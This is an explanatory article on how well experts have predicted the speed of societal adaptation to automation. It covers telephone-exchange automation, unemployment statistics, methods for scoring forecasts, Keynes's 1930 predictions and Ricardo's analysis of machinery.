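# How well experts have predicted the speed at which societies adapt to automation

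## What it means for a society to adapt to automation, and how to time it

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It removes jobs from some towns and occupations. In response, firms hire for other kinds of work, workers move, change occupations or retire, and wages shift. Adaptation is the process by which employment, wages and incomes recover after a technology or trade shock removes jobs. For two centuries, economists, engineers and public officials have forecast how long that process takes.

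Economists cite history both to reassure and to warn about whether workers will adapt to artificial intelligence. Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs' research arm, argued in the bank's *How will AI impact the labor market* (June 2026) that technology will lead to new work "as it always has". A month later, Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

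Both claims could be true, although they sound like opposites. Briggs was talking about the number of jobs in the long run, and Korinek about the time available to prepare. Briggs conceded that the "bigger question" is whether job creation picks up fast enough. To judge either claim against history, we have to decide who is supposed to adapt and when to start measuring.

### Four levels of adaptation

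Adaptation can be measured at different levels, by the recovery of the whole economy, a place, an occupation, or displaced workers (people who lost a job because the work was automated, moved or closed down). The same shock can look absorbed at one level but not at another.

The automation of American telephone exchanges is unusually easy to study because it reached similar towns at different times, partly by luck. Until the late 1910s, operators, most of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators with dial equipment in exchanges serving over half of the country. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared towns that had switched with similar towns that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town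 ten miles away, switched in 1939.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a town switched, and it did not recover. Later cohorts of young women in those towns were still as likely to have a job as before, because they became typists, secretaries or food service workers instead. Existing operators did worse. Those over 25 at the census before the switch were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than their counterparts in other towns. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. An official who checked only young women's employment would have missed these losses. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found a similar split after the surge of Chinese imports in *Places versus people*, with jobs returning to the places but, on average,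 not to the workers who had lost them.

Recovery of an occupation is itself ambiguous, since its numbers and its pay can move in opposite directions. Neil Thompson of MIT gave Goldman Sachs two examples. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job, and pay fell while the number of drivers grew. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on better pay. (Bank tellers, whose numbers held up long after the cash machine arrived, raise the same difficulty.)

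Comparisons between towns reveal little about the whole economy, because a national boom or slump affects all of them. The long-run figures for the US economy as a whole are comforting. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) reports that about 60% of US workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But that figure covers more than eighty years and doesn't measure how long anyone waited for new work. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, points out that the pace was uneven. Since about 1980, the economy has created fewer jobs for workers without a college degree than before, and the share of men without a degree who have work has fallen considerably.

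### The chain from invention to recovery

Several steps lie between a new machine and a recovered income, and a forecast can fail at any of them.

The chain starts with a usable machine, which must do more than perform well in a demonstration. In Thompson's example of a doctor's front desk, software may be able to handle the conversation, but it also needs access to private medical records and has to be worth its cost. The next step is the adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and becoming widely used. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). A long lag gives a country time to adapt, and Korinek's "decades to adapt" refers to nations. It may give an individual very little time, because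 in most of the smaller cities every subscriber switched to dial at once and the operators' jobs disappeared immediately.

Once in use, the machine takes over a few tasks in some jobs, which survive, and nearly all the tasks in others. Employers can then cut jobs by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave, which is easy to overlook. Telephone operators made up only about 2% of employed young women at any moment, but most stayed briefly, so a larger share held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the peak cohorts. A count of layoffs would not include these women, because they never lost a job.

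Recovery depends on new demand and new kinds of work. In the telephone case, most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for workers who had become easy to hire. The usual explanation, that automation makes things cheaper and customers spend the savings elsewhere, seems not to fit this case because the productivity gains were low. In towns dominated by manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the job losses appear to have outweighed the new work, so the case does not prove that labor markets always recover on their own.

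Workers still have to reach the new jobs, by changing trade, employer or town. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities and found 51 of them employed a year later, 18 at the telephone company and 33 elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards. Wages and incomes are thus the last stage of adaptation, and they can lag well behind employment.

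### What the usual measures leave out

Each step has its own statistics, and each statistic has a blind spot.

| Step | Usual measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usable machine | Date of first working system; test results | Cost, and access to the information the task requires |
| Adoption lag | Years until a given share of firms or towns use it | How much of their work they hand over |
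| Tasks removed | Share of tasks or hours the machine takes over | Whether those were the expert tasks |
| Jobs lost or not filled | Layoffs; unemployment rate | People never hired; people who stopped looking |
| New demand and new work | Employment-to-population ratio; share of workers in new occupations | Hours, pay, and who holds the new jobs |
| Movement of workers | Share of displaced workers back in a job; migration | Pay in the new job |
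| Wages and incomes | Real wages (wages after inflation); earnings after job loss | For real wages, everyone without a wage; for earnings after job loss, people who never got a first job |

The unemployment rate is the most closely watched measure and the most problematic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines people without jobs as unemployed only if they are available for work and either actively looked for it in the previous four weeks or are awaiting recall from a layoff. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week is employed. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

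In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 620 have jobs and 30 are searching for one, so the unemployment rate is 30 out of 650, or 4.6%. A warehouse then automates and 40 people lose their jobs. If all 40 search for work, the rate rises to 10.8%. If all 40 give up, it rises only to 4.9%, because people who aren't searching are not counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force. In both cases, the employment-to-population ratio, the share of all adults with a job, falls from 62% to 58%.

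Some displaced workers do drop out in this way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years between January 2023 and December 2025. The count covers jobs lost to closures, moves, shortage of work and abolished positions, and does not separate out those lost to automation. By January 2026, 66.1% of these workers had jobs again, while 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labor force, according to the bureau's companion note, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). The bureau also publishes broader unemployment rates that include discouraged workers and others who want a job, but these still omit most people who last looked for work more than a year ago.

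The employment-to-population ratio includes people who have stopped looking for work, but it also falls when more teenagers stay in school, as they did in the 1920s and 1930s. And it counts displaced workers as fully recovered even if they find only a few hours of badly paid work. Average real wages can rise after a shock if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs.

Earnings after job loss come closest to measuring what a displaced worker experiences. Researchers follow the same people for years and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. Autor and colleagues cite research from 1993 showing that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs, whatever the cause, tended to earn permanently less. Such evidence is scarce and arrives late. Because many of the telephone operators had married and changed their names, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them by matching census records with family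 trees from a genealogy website, some eighty years after the event. Even then they had to infer pay from each woman's occupation, because the census did not record income before 1940. Forecasters at the time had no such evidence, which is one reason confident statements about places and totals are much more common than confident statements about people.

### Adjustment time

Adjustment time is the number of years until a stated share of the loss, here usually half, has been made up. It starts when the jobs disappear, not when the machine is invented. The loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the shock, which in practice is estimated by comparing the affected places or people with similar ones.

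Suppose a region is 10,000 jobs short and closes 10% of the remaining gap each year. It regains 1,000 jobs in the first year, 900 in the second, 810 in the third. If $G_0$ is the initial gap and $r$ the share closed each year, the gap after $t$ years is

$$G_t = G_0(1-r)^t$$

and half of it is gone after

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.1$ this gives about 6.6 years. About 35% of the gap remains after ten years and 12% after twenty, though a reader might take "10% a year" to mean that the gap closes in ten.

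The formula assumes that the whole loss is eventually recovered. If 30% of the loss is permanent and the rest shrinks by the same 10% a year, the time to recover half rises from 6.6 years to nearly 12. If half or more is permanent, recovery never reaches the halfway point, so there is no adjustment time to report. This is unlikely for total national employment but a real possibility for the earnings of people who lost a career at fifty.

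The same arithmetic can be used to test a forecast. In 2025 Goldman Sachs argued that technological unemployment, which occurs when machines remove work faster than people find new work, tends to disappear after two years. If "disappear" means falling by nine-tenths, the economy must close about 68% of the gap each year. Briggs's June 2026 forecast is that AI will displace 9% of American workers over ten years, or 0.9% a year, and that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any year. At the 68% rate, the share of the workforce still waiting for work never exceeds about 1.3%. If the economy closed only 10% of the gap each year, the same displacement would leave nearly 6% waiting for work by the tenth year.

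How fast automation arrives matters as much as how fast society absorbs it. If that 9% arrives within three years and the absorption rate stays at the fast 68%, the gap peaks at about 4.2%. Korinek warns about this kind of rapid arrival, and past quick recoveries from technologies that arrived slowly don't show that the warning is wrong.

### Reassuring and alarming statements

A statement that adjustment will be quick, mild or widely shared is reassuring, and one that it will be slow, severe or very unequal is alarming. Statements of either kind fall into five claim types, depending on what they are about. The invented forecasts below, about warehouse robots, illustrate these types.

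| Claim type | Reassuring example | Alarming example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Robots will pick under a tenth of parcels in 2035." | "Robots will pick most parcels by 2030." |
| Total employment | "The country will have more jobs in 2035 than now." | "Unemployment will pass 15%." |
| Speed | "Warehouse towns will regain half the lost jobs in three years." | "They will need fifteen." |
| Distribution | "Displaced pickers will earn what they earned before." | "Pickers over fifty will bear most of the loss." |
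| Remedy | "A six-month course will restore most pickers' pay." | "Retraining will not raise their pay." |

The labels apply to statements, not people. Acemoglu joined the July 2026 call for urgent preparation one month after telling Goldman Sachs to expect limited net job losses, below "two to four percent", within five years. A single text can also contain statements with different labels. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, all at Google or its parent company, argue in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) that technology has not led to mass unemployment and that AI could widen income inequality.

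A single sentence can contain both a reassuring and an alarming prediction. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, wrote in Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead* (2012) that economists had predicted people would find other jobs, "albeit possibly after a long period of painful adjustment", and that they had by and large been right. The reassuring claim is about total employment and the alarming one is about speed, though the word "possibly" makes the claim about speed almost impossible to get wrong.

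## How to turn a past statement into a claim that can be scored

Many expert statements about automation contain a hedge like Rogoff's "possibly". Brundage (2015) complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that people who debate AI and technological unemployment rarely explain their theories in enough detail to be tested. A grader therefore has to decide what a statement claimed before judging whether it came true. The rules for deciding this have to be set before scoring begins, because a generous grader and a strict one can reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

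### Choosing the statements

The grader should pick the sample before looking at any outcomes. People tend to remember forecasts that were absurdly wrong or uncannily right, so a sample drawn from memory will contain too many of both. One way to reduce this bias is to take a list that someone else made for another purpose, such as Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and grade everyone on it.

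For each episode, from mechanization to AI, the sample includes the official inquiries, the expert panels (the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, polled one in 1964), and the most cited reassuring statement and the most cited alarming one. This rule is fixed, but the sample is not random. Committees hedge because their members have to agree on a text, while much-cited authors are often bold. Some statements are famous because they turned out to be badly wrong, so hindsight still affects the selection. Forecasts by employers, union officials and town councils are mostly missing because they are rarely quoted. If six in ten of the sampled statements prove right, it therefore doesn't follow that experts in general are right six times in ten.

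### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose a minister had said in 1980, "Half the offices in this city will have word processors by 1990, and if we fund retraining, the typists they replace will soon find work on similar pay." The statement makes a claim about technology (half the offices will have word processors), one about speed (the typists will soon find work) and one about distribution (their pay will be similar). Each should be scored separately, because the minister could be right about how many offices get word processors but wrong about what happens to the typists.

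For each claim, the grader writes down a quantity, a population, a place and a date. The claim about offices includes all four. The claim about the typists' next jobs has a population and a place, but "soon" is not a date. A grader who decides that it means two years is scoring their own forecast, so it is fairer to try every reasonable reading. If a third of the typists were still looking for work ten years later, the claim is false on every reading. If most typists needed three years, the claim is true on some readings and false on others, and the grader should report that.

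The claim keeps any conditions in the original statement. The minister promised recovery only "if we fund retraining", so this is a conditional forecast, which applies only if its condition is met. If retraining was never funded, nobody can score the claims about jobs and pay, whatever happened to the typists.

Next, the grader chooses the outcome series, the statistic used to score the claim, before looking at its values. The series should match both the outcome and the group of people the forecaster named. The city's unemployment rate would be a poor choice for the typists, because they are a small share of the workforce and those who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. If two series fit equally well, the grader reports both.

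The scale has four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The outcome matches the quantity and the date |
| Partly right | The direction is right, but the size or the date is clearly off |
| Wrong | The outcome went the other way, or the miss was large enough to mislead anyone who planned by the forecast |
| Cannot be scored | The statement lacks a quantity or a date, its condition never came about, or no usable statistic exists |

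"Cannot be scored" earns no half marks. If it did, forecasters could raise their scores by being vague.

A claim with a date also gets a timing error, which is the year the event happened minus the year the forecaster gave. If the forecast was that half the city's offices would have word processors by 1990, and this happened in 1994, the error is +4 years. If the event has still not happened, the error is at least the number of years since the forecast date. For adaptation, the timing error can matter more than the verdict, because a recovery that comes fifteen years late does little to help a 50-year-old typist.

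Finally, the grader compares the forecast with a naive one that takes no expertise, such as "no change" or "the old trend continues". In a country with a growing population, "there will be more jobs in ten years" is nearly always right and deserves little credit. If $E_f$ is the size of the forecaster's error and $E_n$ that of the naive forecast, the forecaster's skill is

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_f}{E_n}$$

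A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast that scores below zero is worse than the naive forecast. Suppose unemployment is 5%, an expert predicts it will reach 12%, and it rises to 6%. The expert was right about the direction but missed by 6 points, while the naive forecast of no change would have missed by 1. The skill score is therefore −5, and the verdict is "wrong".

### Claims with probabilities

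A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance is not simply wrong if it fails to happen, since one such event in ten should fail. The usual measure for these claims is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome $o$ counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For $N$ forecasts, the grader takes the average:

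$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If the forecaster says 90% and the event doesn't happen, the score is $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$. If it happens, the score is $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. Saying 50% every time is a convenient naive forecast, and it always scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, misplaced confidence raises the score sharply. If the event doesn't happen, a 60% forecast scores only 0.36 instead of 0.81.

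Few experts before the 21st century attached probabilities to their predictions about jobs, so most of the historical cases can be scored only with the four verdicts. Converting "likely" to 70% would be a mistake, like assigning a date to "soon", because it adds precision that the expert didn't give.

### Keynes's 1930 essay

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) shows how much the wording matters. In it, Keynes, the leading British economist of the day, tried to look a century ahead. He first gave it as a talk in 1928, expanded it into a lecture in June 1930 and published it that October, during the slump. It contains a forecast about incomes, a remark about working hours and a reassurance about technological unemployment.

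Keynes's forecast about incomes is a good example of a claim that can be scored. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life "in progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high, which gives a clear date and quantity but doesn't specify the countries. For Britain, Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that by 2011 real output per person was already 5.15 times its 1931 level, and real consumption per person 4.68 times. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) reproduces historical figures whose compilers doubt the accuracy of British price data for 1908 to 1950, so the starting point is uncertain. But output per person in 2011 would have to be overstated by more than a fifth to fall below Keynes's range.

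U.S. real GDP per person was about eight times as high in March 2026 as in 1930. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts 1930 output at $1,090 billion in 2017 prices. Dividing that by a population of about 123.5 million, derived from the bureau's *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026) and *Average of GDP and GDI* (2025), gives roughly $8,800 per person. The online series *US Real GDP Per Capita* gives $70,434 for March 2026. (The series is labeled as being in 2012 dollars, but its 1933 low matches the bureau's 2017-price figures.) The multiple is 7.2 if measured from 1929, which is arguably a fairer starting point because 1930 was a slump year and Keynes's talk dates from before the crash. Measured from 1930, a few more years of growth would carry the United States above Keynes's range, though he added that far greater progress was conceivable.

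Keynes also did much better than a naive forecast that extended past growth. He estimated that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age. If that took the 230 years since 1700, incomes grew 0.6% a year, and another century at that rate would less than double them. His forecast of a four- to eightfold rise required growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. It scores as "right", with four years left before the deadline.

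The fifteen-hour week is harder to judge. Keynes expected people to share out the remaining work, and wrote that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem" of idleness "for a great while". Read strictly, this is a suggested remedy rather than a prediction. Most economists have read it as a forecast, and on that reading it is failing. Fifteen hours a week is 780 a year. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), lists 1,796 hours for the United States in 2024, 1,512 for Britain and 1,331 for Germany. These OECD figures are better suited to comparisons over time than between countries, but none is near 780. The average workweek in American private-sector jobs was 34.4 hours in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If hours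 keep falling at the average pace since 1995, Germany will reach 780 about eighty years after 2024, and Britain and the United States after roughly three hundred.

On this claim, Keynes's forecast was slightly less accurate than a forecast of no change. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A straight line from 2,500 hours in 1931 to Keynes's 780 in 2030 passes through 1,110 in 2011, which is 730 hours too low. A forecast of no change would have been 660 hours too high, so Keynes's skill score is −0.11.

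War and population growth are a weak excuse for Keynes's missed forecast of working hours. He assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", and neither condition held. The Second World War began nine years later, and there are now more than twice as many Americans aged 16 and over as there were Americans of all ages in 1930. Under the rule on conditions, a strict grader could decline to score the claim. But Keynes attached the conditions to progress in solving the economic problem, and incomes grew on schedule even though the conditions weren't met.

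The other defense uses a different measure of the outcome. Crafts points out that counting hours during working life leaves out retirement. A British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted 53%, using the life tables and retirement age that experts of the 1930s thought plausible, so the rise exceeded the forecast on this measure. If unpaid work at home is excluded, however, leisure rose by only 42%, which is less than the 57% his forecast implied.

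Crafts makes a sound point about where the gains of growth went, and the need to save for a longer retirement helps explain why people kept working. But lifetime hours are a less persuasive basis for scoring Keynes, because he wrote about shifts and weeks, and Crafts had to construct the lifetime forecast for him. Hours worked per week or year is the series closest to Keynes's words, so the verdict on the forecast is "wrong", with a note that his sentence may have been only a suggestion.

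Keynes's third claim is the only one about the speed of adaptation. He called technological unemployment a "new disease" but said it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment." He did not say how many people it would affect, in which countries, or for how long. A grader checking after ten years would have to mark the claim correct if unemployment had fallen, but could not mark it wrong if unemployment had stayed high, because the phase might still end later. The same would be true after fifty years, so no unemployment figure for any year could show the claim to be wrong.

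Readers disagree about what Keynes meant by the phase. A column in Project Syndicate interprets it as the stock market crash of 1929, although his sentence about it directly follows the definition of technological unemployment. Keynes could have made his claim testable by including a single number, for example "half the lost jobs will be made up within five years". His success in predicting incomes doesn't support his reassurance about speed, because a society can grow eight times richer in a century whether its displaced workers wait two years for new work or twenty.

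| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes four to eight times higher by 2030 | Keynes, 1930 | Total (income, not jobs) | Reassuring | Britain 5.2 times by 2011; United States 7 to 8 times by 2026 | Right |
| Fifteen-hour week by 2030 | Keynes, 1930 | Total employment (hours) | Mixed: abundance, but also idleness | Britain 29 hours a week and United States 35 in 2024, averaged over the year | Wrong, if a forecast |
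| Technological unemployment is "temporary" | Keynes, 1930 | Speed | Reassuring | No length to compare | Cannot be scored |

### What earlier scoring exercises found

Several researchers have scored many old forecasts at once, nearly all of them about technology. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The scale ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not yet" to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

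About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. The panelists differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

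Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, writes that it is hard to tell whether 45% is a good result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were. We should expect far more than 45% of a list of safe bets to come true, and far less of a list of long shots. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser argues that they expected about that share to come true. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% succeeded, their Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant something between 65% and 90%. At 75%, the score improves to 0.34, which is still worse than 0.25.

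Kahn's record on adaptation was no better. In a 1967 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he warned that Americans could have a "catastrophic" amount of leisure by 2000 and would take a generation longer than Europeans to adjust to it. By JILPT's figures, employed Americans worked an average of 1,880 hours in 2000, or 36 a week. Kahn foresaw the office computer but overestimated how much free time it would bring.

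Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, drawn from five sets of sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright had found a similar gap, with about 80% accuracy for computers and communication and less than 50% elsewhere. He attributed it to steady trends in computing power and costs that were already under way in 1967 and that forecasters could extend.

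Kott and Perconti's method raised the forecasters' accuracy score. They dropped statements that were too vague to assess. They also removed conditions, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". This made the test harder for the forecasters, but other choices made it easier. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any advanced country had built and tested a working system, even if no army used it. That standard is sensible for a research manager but much too lenient for anyone interested in jobs, because the automatic telephone exchange would have met it decades before AT&T's operators were affected. The study also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti themselves regard as a serious gap. The same 81 statements are 76% accurate on the average grade, 81% if half credit counts as success,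 and 89% if naming a promising line of research is enough.

Stricter rules on dates give far lower success rates. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A twenty-year forecast could therefore miss by up to six years either way. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. This standard is more relevant here because forecasts of how fast societies adapt are mostly forecasts of dates.

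Kott and Perconti also report a study of mental health care forecasts. In 1981, forecasters sorted 18 scenarios into nine that would happen within thirty years and nine that would not. They got 13 right, or 72%. Unusually, the forecasters could err in both directions, so their score can be fairly compared with chance. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so the result is respectable evidence of skill, though from only 18 cases.

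Reported accuracy varies most for individual futurists. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Under a strict reading of the same list, Kurzweil's accuracy is about 7%. Equally strict readings give about 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Reported accuracy in this literature ranges from 3% to 89%, and much of that range comes from the graders' rules rather than the forecasters.

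### How scoring goes wrong

Collections of failed scares are the most familiar source of distortion. Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of fears about technology, assembled a century of worries about machines and jobs, decade by decade, without stating a rule for what it includes. The collection is useful for finding statements, but nobody can compute a success rate from it. If experts issued a hundred warnings and forty came true, a list of only the other sixty would make it seem that every warning was wrong.

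Selection can also happen within a single text. The archive's entry for the 1930s quotes Keynes on the "new disease" of technological unemployment but omits that he called it temporary, which turns a reassuring statement into an alarming one. Reassuring claims get less scrutiny, and the archive repeats Henry Ford's assertion that a hundred new jobs appear for every job a machine takes without checking it. Anthologies of the opposite kind, which collect complacent experts who laughed at inventions that later succeeded, have the same defect.

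Once a grader knows what happened, a vague prediction seems to have meant exactly that. "Offices will change beyond recognition" could describe mass layoffs or new furniture. Forecasters can also avoid a failed prediction by moving its date. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, eighteen years after his original deadline. A grader who looks only at the latest version will miss the failed prediction. Graders can avoid both problems by scoring the original wording and date, and by writing down what would count as failure before looking up the result. A second, independent grader also helps, since disagreement between the two usually points to a vague claim.

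Warnings that prompt action are harder to score. Suppose an official warns that a town losing 1,000 jobs will need fifteen years to regain half of them. The government responds by moving an agency with 400 posts there, and the town reaches the halfway mark in four years. The forecast failed, but perhaps only because people believed it. Economists and sociologists call this a self-defeating forecast. Kahn and Wiener wrote openly, in passages that Muehlhauser quotes, that policy research tries to anticipate events and also to make desirable ones more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

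A reassuring forecast can make itself wrong in the same way. If the official had promised a quick recovery, the government might have sent nothing, and the recovery might have taken fifteen years. Similarly, when experts say an occupation is doomed, fewer young people train for it, and those already in it may face less competition for the remaining jobs.

Some government program can be found after almost any alarm, so the existence of one is not enough to excuse a failed warning. The grader should look for evidence that the action came after the warning and partly because of it, that it was large enough to account for the difference, and that similar places without it fared as badly as the forecaster feared. In the example, 400 posts are most of the 500 jobs that the town had to regain, so the excuse is plausible. If a comparable town without an agency also recovered in four years, the excuse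 fails and the verdict is "wrong". If the excuse holds, the warning amounts to a forecast of what would happen without action, and the verdict is "cannot be scored". The verdict is not "right", because nobody observed whether recovery without the agency would have taken the fifteen years that the official predicted.

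## Scoring the forecasts about machinery, 1800 to 1940

In the early nineteenth century, British economists and workers argued about what power looms, threshing machines and steam engines would do to people who worked by hand. Few of them put a date on their forecasts. The date matters because some of the optimistic forecasts are wrong when checked after ten years but right after eighty.

### The compensation argument

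Economists who welcomed machines argued that workers displaced by them would find new work elsewhere in the economy, a claim known as the compensation argument. Its best-known defenders were the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say and the Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch. In an 1830 book on political economy, McCulloch accepted that machinery sometimes forces workers to change employment, but argued that it never tends to reduce the demand for labour and usually increases it.

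David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, explained the argument with an example about stockings. If a new machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. Their employers still have the capital that used to pay them, and idle capital earns nothing, so they hire workers to make something else. People will buy it because their desire for comforts has no clear limit. Stockings also become cheaper, so the same money wages buy more.

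Ricardo had long believed this, and had concluded that workers would share equally with other classes in the benefits. The argument contains a claim about total employment (the demand for labour will not fall) and one about distribution (workers will gain as much as everyone else). The only part that bears on speed is the statement that moving from one trade to another involves some "inconvenience".

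Other economists were a little more specific. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) cites James Steuart, who argued in 1767 that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only temporarily. John Stuart Mill went further in 1848 and doubted that improvements often harmed the working classes as a whole, even temporarily.

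### Ricardo's numerical example

Ricardo described the stocking argument and withdrew it in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his book in 1821. He argued that the capital that paid the dismissed workers may no longer be available to hire them, because the employer has put it into the machine.

His example is an employer with £20,000 of capital, £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. The employer keeps £2,000 as profit, a return of 10%, and uses the rest to pay the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

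| | Before the machine | While workers build it | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machinery produced | None | £7,500 | None |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year the employer is as rich as before, but half of the year's product is a machine instead of food and other necessaries. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 of necessaries remains to pay wages, 58% less than before. From then on, the smaller workforce has to produce only £7,500 a year to cover its wages and his profit. He therefore has no reason to reverse the decision, although total output has halved and most of his workers are unemployed.

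The example depends on the idea that wages come out of a fixed fund, an idea economists later abandoned. An employer who can borrow, or who pays wages out of current sales, need not cut jobs to buy a machine. Ricardo also limited his own conclusion, explaining that he had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions were gradual and mostly used new savings. He added that cheaper goods would help employers save more, and that these savings "must soon" create a larger fund for wages than the one lost.

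Ricardo did not say how soon the lost wages would be replaced, and his chapter does not give the savings rate that this depends on. If the employer in his example saved a quarter of his profit each year and spent it on wages, half of the lost £7,500 would be replaced in seven and a half years. If he saved a tenth, it would take nearly nineteen years. Both figures ignore any profit earned on the savings.

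In the chapter's alarming forecast, Ricardo claimed only that workers suffer when machinery reduces total output. British output grew, so as far as national figures can show, that condition was never met and the forecast cannot be scored. He also wrote that if total output did not fall, the situation of all classes would improve, and that of workers "considerably". That condition did hold, so this second forecast can be scored.

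### Wages and output

Friedrich Engels, the German socialist, described the results of mechanization in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) and accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels’ pause* (2009), Robert Allen tested that picture against the most widely used estimates of British output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

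Allen also gives annual growth rates for shorter periods. Compounding them gives a rough estimate of how workers were faring 10, 30 and 80 years after Ricardo's chapter.

| Years after 1821 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7% | +1% |
| 30 | +34% | +20% |
| 80 | +125% | +149% |

The claim that workers would gain equally is wrong after ten years, partly right after thirty and right after eighty. Measured against a naive forecast of flat wages, which had been accurate since 1800, its skill score is far below zero after ten years, meaning the naive forecast did much better, but rises to 0.3 after thirty and 0.8 after eighty. Ricardo's second forecast, that workers' situation would improve considerably if output held up, also fails after ten years, but it passes after thirty if a 20% rise counts as considerable.

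The result also depends on the starting date. If we measure from 1800, when the new technology began to affect the national economy, wages still hadn't caught up with output per worker by 1880. Wages had risen by 78% and output per worker by 107%.

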